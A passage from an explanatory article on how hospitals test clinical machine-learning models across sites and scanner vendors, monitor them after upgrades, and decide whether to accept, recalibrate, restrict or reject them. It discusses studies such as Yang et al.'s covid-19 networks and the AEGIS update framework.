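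The audit takes one analyst and some computing time, and it needs no new patients. Hospitals rarely have the developer's training data, but they can ask the developer to run the audit, or run it on their own test data, where a shortcut could make a bad model look good.

### Predicting the site and leaving out a vendor

A hospital can use the detectability step by itself to see how far its data differ from the developer's. An analyst mixes inputs from both sites and trains a classifier to predict which site each one came from. An AUC near 0.5 means that this classifier can't distinguish the two sites' inputs, and an AUC near 1 means that the inputs differ consistently. A hospital can also run the same test on its own images from before and after an upgrade, without sharing data.

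A classifier that predicts the hospital from the model's inputs may have a high AUC because of differences that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a high AUC isn't a reason to reject the model. Zech and colleagues' network could identify a hospital almost perfectly, but how much the pneumonia model relied on this depended on the training data. A model may also fail at a new site even when the AUC is low. If two hospitals had identical vital signs and laboratory results but coded sepsis differently, a classifier given only those inputs could not distinguish them.

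Leave-one-vendor-out validation tests the model's accuracy directly. The developer trains the model on images from every manufacturer but one, tests it on the excluded manufacturer's images, and repeats this for each of the others. Verboom and colleagues similarly left out one dataset at a time.

Suppose the sensitivities for four excluded manufacturers are 88%, 87%, 86% and 61%. The average is about 81%, but a hospital with the fourth manufacturer's machines would miss almost four in ten cases. Buyers should therefore ask for the result for each manufacturer rather than the average. As in other comparisons between manufacturers, differences between the patients could also explain part of the gap.

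This test is of limited use to a hospital whose scanner manufacturer is already in the training data. The final product will be trained on data from all four manufacturers, so it differs from every model the developer tested. The results show how well the developer's approach works on unfamiliar equipment, which is useful evidence about the next scanner a hospital might buy. However, even four good results are a small sample of what manufacturers may do in future.

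### Running the model without showing the scores

In *silent running*, the model receives live data and produces scores, but staff don't see them. The Boston sepsis study ran its model this way, so the alerts couldn't affect who got a sepsis label.

Silent running can reveal faults that don't appear in old records, such as a laboratory result that reaches the model three hours late or a renamed test that stops arriving. It also shows how many alerts staff would get in an ordinary week, but not whether they would act on them or start to ignore them.

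The main drawback is the time required, especially for rare conditions. A hospital with ten sepsis cases a month has 20 after two months. If the model flags 16 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 92%. After ten months and 100 cases, the same sensitivity would have an interval from 71% to 87%. The share of patients flagged is much quicker to measure because every patient counts towards it.

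### A new threshold or more training

If silent running shows that the model misses too many cases, the hospital can choose a new threshold using scores from its own patients with known outcomes. It should then check the threshold on different patients. Retraining also changes the model itself and needs more data. It requires access to the model's weights, which a vendor may not provide.

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared these options at four NHS trusts. They trained a neural network at each trust to identify covid-19 in emergency patients from vital signs and routine blood tests. They then tested each network at the other three trusts unchanged, with a new threshold meant to catch 85% of cases, and after more training on local patients. The table gives the average for the three imported networks at each trust.

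| Trust | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, retrained | AUC before retraining | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 76% | 80% | 81% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Portsmouth | 67% | 79% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Birmingham | 71% | 88% | 86% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.92 | 0.93 |

At Portsmouth, the AUC was 0.87 whether the networks caught 67% of cases or 79%. Catching the extra cases also produced more false positives. Retraining raised the AUC by no more than 0.02.

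The new thresholds missed the 85% target at Oxford and Portsmouth. Oxford's threshold was set using local data from before the pandemic and from its first wave, while the test patients came from the second wave, so the illness or the patients may have changed. The Bedfordshire figures are rough because only 29 of the test patients there had covid-19.

The study may also overstate how badly an unchanged model would perform. Yang and colleagues assumed that a hospital couldn't get the developer's data preparation, so each trust rescaled its measurements around its own average. Suppose two hospitals have average C-reactive protein levels of 40 and 80, both with a standard deviation of 40. A patient with a level of 80 is one standard deviation above average at the first hospital and exactly average at the second, so the network receives different inputs for the same blood test result. A hospital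 should ask for the developer's scaling values before it decides a model has failed.

Yang and colleagues describe all the options as clinically effective because more than 95.9% of the patients whom the networks cleared were free of covid-19. That lower bound is only slightly above the 95.6% that a test would have scored at Birmingham by clearing everybody, since only 4.4% of the test patients there had the disease.

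The labels in this study came from a viral test. A hospital that has only billing codes to use as labels should be much more careful about retraining, for the reasons given earlier.

### Monitoring by machine and software version

A model that has passed every test can still fail after a later upgrade. Rotalinti (2026) notes that new technology can change a model's input data by measuring more accurately, so even an upgrade that improves measurement is a reason to test the model again.

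The simplest form of monitoring is to store the machine and software version with every score and count the flags for each. Suppose a screening service has five machines, each used for 400 women a month, and the model flags 5% of women. Each machine should have about 20 flags a month, and chance will rarely take the count outside the range of 7 to 33. If an upgrade cuts one machine's rate to 1%, its count will fall to about four, below that range. But the total for all five machines will fall only from 100 to 84, which is within its normal range of 71 to 129, so someone who watched only the total would miss the change.

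Counting flags takes little work and needs no diagnoses. It won't reveal a model that flags the usual number of women but the wrong ones, so the service also has to check the flags against confirmed cancers as they come in. For a proxy label, the service should repeat a small chart review each year and after any change in coding rules.

Nobody has good general evidence on how large a change should trigger action. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) explains that real, labelled examples of such changes are rare and that hospitals seldom share them. Researchers often create artificial examples, which tend to be contrived. The paper leaves each site to decide which changes to act on.

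More evidence may come from a project announced in December 2026. The FDA has hired ECRI, a non-profit that tests medical devices, to collect 12 months of performance data on AI devices in American hospitals. ECRI (2026) says hospitals lack a consistent way to know whether their AI tools work as intended. ECRI is still recruiting hospitals, so there are no results yet.

### AEGIS: rules for approving an update

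When monitoring shows that something has changed, someone has to decide whether to replace the model. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* quotes Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden as saying that most AI medical devices don't learn after approval, so every improvement requires retraining and a new validation. His team published AEGIS, a framework for making these decisions, in npj Digital Medicine in October 2026.

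*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for manufacturers, who can agree some future changes with regulators in advance. Under the framework, manufacturers keep one test set fixed and never train on it. They test the model in use on each new batch of patients, then add that batch to the training data for the next version. They then assess separately whether the new version is fit to release and whether the current one is still safe.

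For a sepsis model, the team applied these rules to the new version in order:

1. Reject it if its sensitivity on the fixed test set is below 65%.
2. Send it for clinical review if it is only just above the minimum, or if its sensitivity is more than 1.5 percentage points below that of the first approved version.
3. Approve it on condition of closer monitoring if between 30% and 70% of the input variables have shifted in the new batch, or if there are concerns about fairness or about how the model reaches its predictions.
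4. Otherwise approve it.

The current version of the model triggers an alarm if its performance on the new batch is too low or has dropped too far, or if more than 90% of the variables have shifted. The team tested these rules on batches of public intensive care records, some of which they had deliberately altered.

| Cycle | New batch | Sensitivity | AUC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Patients from the original hospital | 72% to 75% | 0.92 | Approve |
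| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 81% | 0.92 | Approve with closer monitoring |
| 7 | Original hospital | 70% | 0.92 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme false values | 70% | 0.92 | Approve, with an alarm |
| 9 | Original hospital | 82% | 0.92 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted labels and inputs | 43% | 0.91 | Reject, with an alarm |

In the last cycle, the model missed more than half of the sepsis cases although its AUC had barely changed, so a team that monitored only the AUC would have released it.

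The preprint seems to break its own rules in cycle 8. It records the new version as approved, even though that version's sensitivity was 2.6 points below the first version's, a bigger drop than the one that sent cycle 7 to clinical review. Rule 3 also has an odd gap, because a batch in which every variable has shifted isn't a reason to withhold full approval of the new version.

The fixed test set came entirely from the original hospital, so the sensitivities do not measure how well the model worked at the second one. The choice of test set also mattered in a trial where networks outlined brain tumours on MRI. Its fixed test set held scans taken after treatment. When the team began adding scans from before surgery to the training data, the Dice score rose from 0.89 to 0.93 on new batches but fell from 0.74 to 0.70 on the fixed set. AEGIS rejected the later versions, which was right for treated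 patients but perhaps not for those awaiting surgery.

Afdideh and colleagues present both trials as demonstrations of the method, not the models, and their thresholds only as illustrations. They didn't measure the staff time or computing the method requires. A hospital can still borrow the most useful parts: the fixed test set, the limits agreed in advance, and the separate check on the model already in use. It should build the test set from its own patients.

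### One good external study or repeated local tests

Researchers disagree about how much of this testing each hospital should do. Some think a developer should prove that a model generalises by testing it at several outside hospitals, after which other hospitals can rely on the result. Others think testing elsewhere cannot establish how the model will perform at a particular hospital, so each hospital has to test it before use and again after every important change.

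A model that works at many different hospitals probably doesn't depend on shortcuts specific to one of them, and a large external validation study can include enough cases to measure sensitivity precisely. Sepsis Watch's results at four new emergency departments are much stronger evidence than a small hospital's test with 20 cases.

But success at other hospitals is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that works at all ten hospitals in a random sample could still fail at up to about a quarter of all hospitals. In practice the sample is rarely random, because hospitals that take part in research tend to be larger and better equipped. A site can also change after the study, as Grampian did with each upgrade.

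The covid-19 study supports the local approach. Yang and colleagues also trained a single network on data from all four trusts. On average, the imported single-trust networks ranked patients better than this pooled network at three trusts and about as well at the fourth. They conclude that adapting a model to each site is crucial, but the unchanged networks did well at Bedfordshire, so adaptation isn't always necessary.

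Regulatory clearance doesn't show that a proxy or processed input is acceptable either. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Some of the others may have good retrospective studies, but a hospital can't assume that from the clearance.

The strongest objection to repeated local testing is that small hospitals lack the cases and the staff. The Digital Medicine Society says that smaller and poorer organisations are often left to work out AI monitoring on their own. Large ones struggle too, and according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. If each needed the 83-hour chart review described above, the new ones alone would take about 1,000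 hours a month. But many wouldn't need one, and at Mount Sinai in New York a dedicated team tests only the higher-risk tools before use.

A small hospital often can't measure sensitivity by itself, so the objection holds for that test, but it is much weaker for the others. Any hospital can count flags for each machine or scan a phantom, and a few dozen paired images can reveal a shift in scores. Small hospitals with the same equipment and software version could also pool their cases. They are less likely to have the same coding habits, so each would still have to review some of its own charts if the model relied on billing codes.

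### Accept, recalibrate, restrict or reject

The results should lead to one of four decisions.

| Decision | For a proxy | For a processed input |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Its errors are within the agreed limit for every important group of patients | The model flags nearly the same patients with both versions, and its errors are within the limit |
| Accept with recalibration | The model ranks patients well against chart review, but its predicted risks are too high or too low | Scores have shifted, and a new threshold works on patients who weren't used to choose it |
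| Restrict | It is reliable only for some patients or some purposes | The model works only on some machines or software versions |
| Reject | It puts sicker patients below healthier ones, and no better label is available | The model can no longer separate sick patients from healthy ones |

Whether a proxy or processed input is acceptable depends on the use as well as the data. A model that predicts spending accurately is acceptable for planning an insurer's budget, but not for choosing which of a hospital's patients have the greatest need. Mia needed recalibration in Grampian, with a separate threshold for each software version. The Hologic density network had an AUC of 0.56 on GE images, which would justify rejecting it for GE machines.

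If a hospital can't run the test that matters, it shouldn't treat the missing result as a pass. It can limit the model to uses where a doctor checks every case anyway, or not use the model at all.

A result can also be too uncertain to decide on. Suppose the hospital in the first example had required that at least 60% of sepsis cases have the code. The estimate of 56% is too low, but the interval from 42% to 69% includes 60%. The hospital could review another 1,200 uncoded charts to narrow the interval. Until then, it could use the code only where missed cases do little harm, such as finding former sepsis patients to interview about their care.
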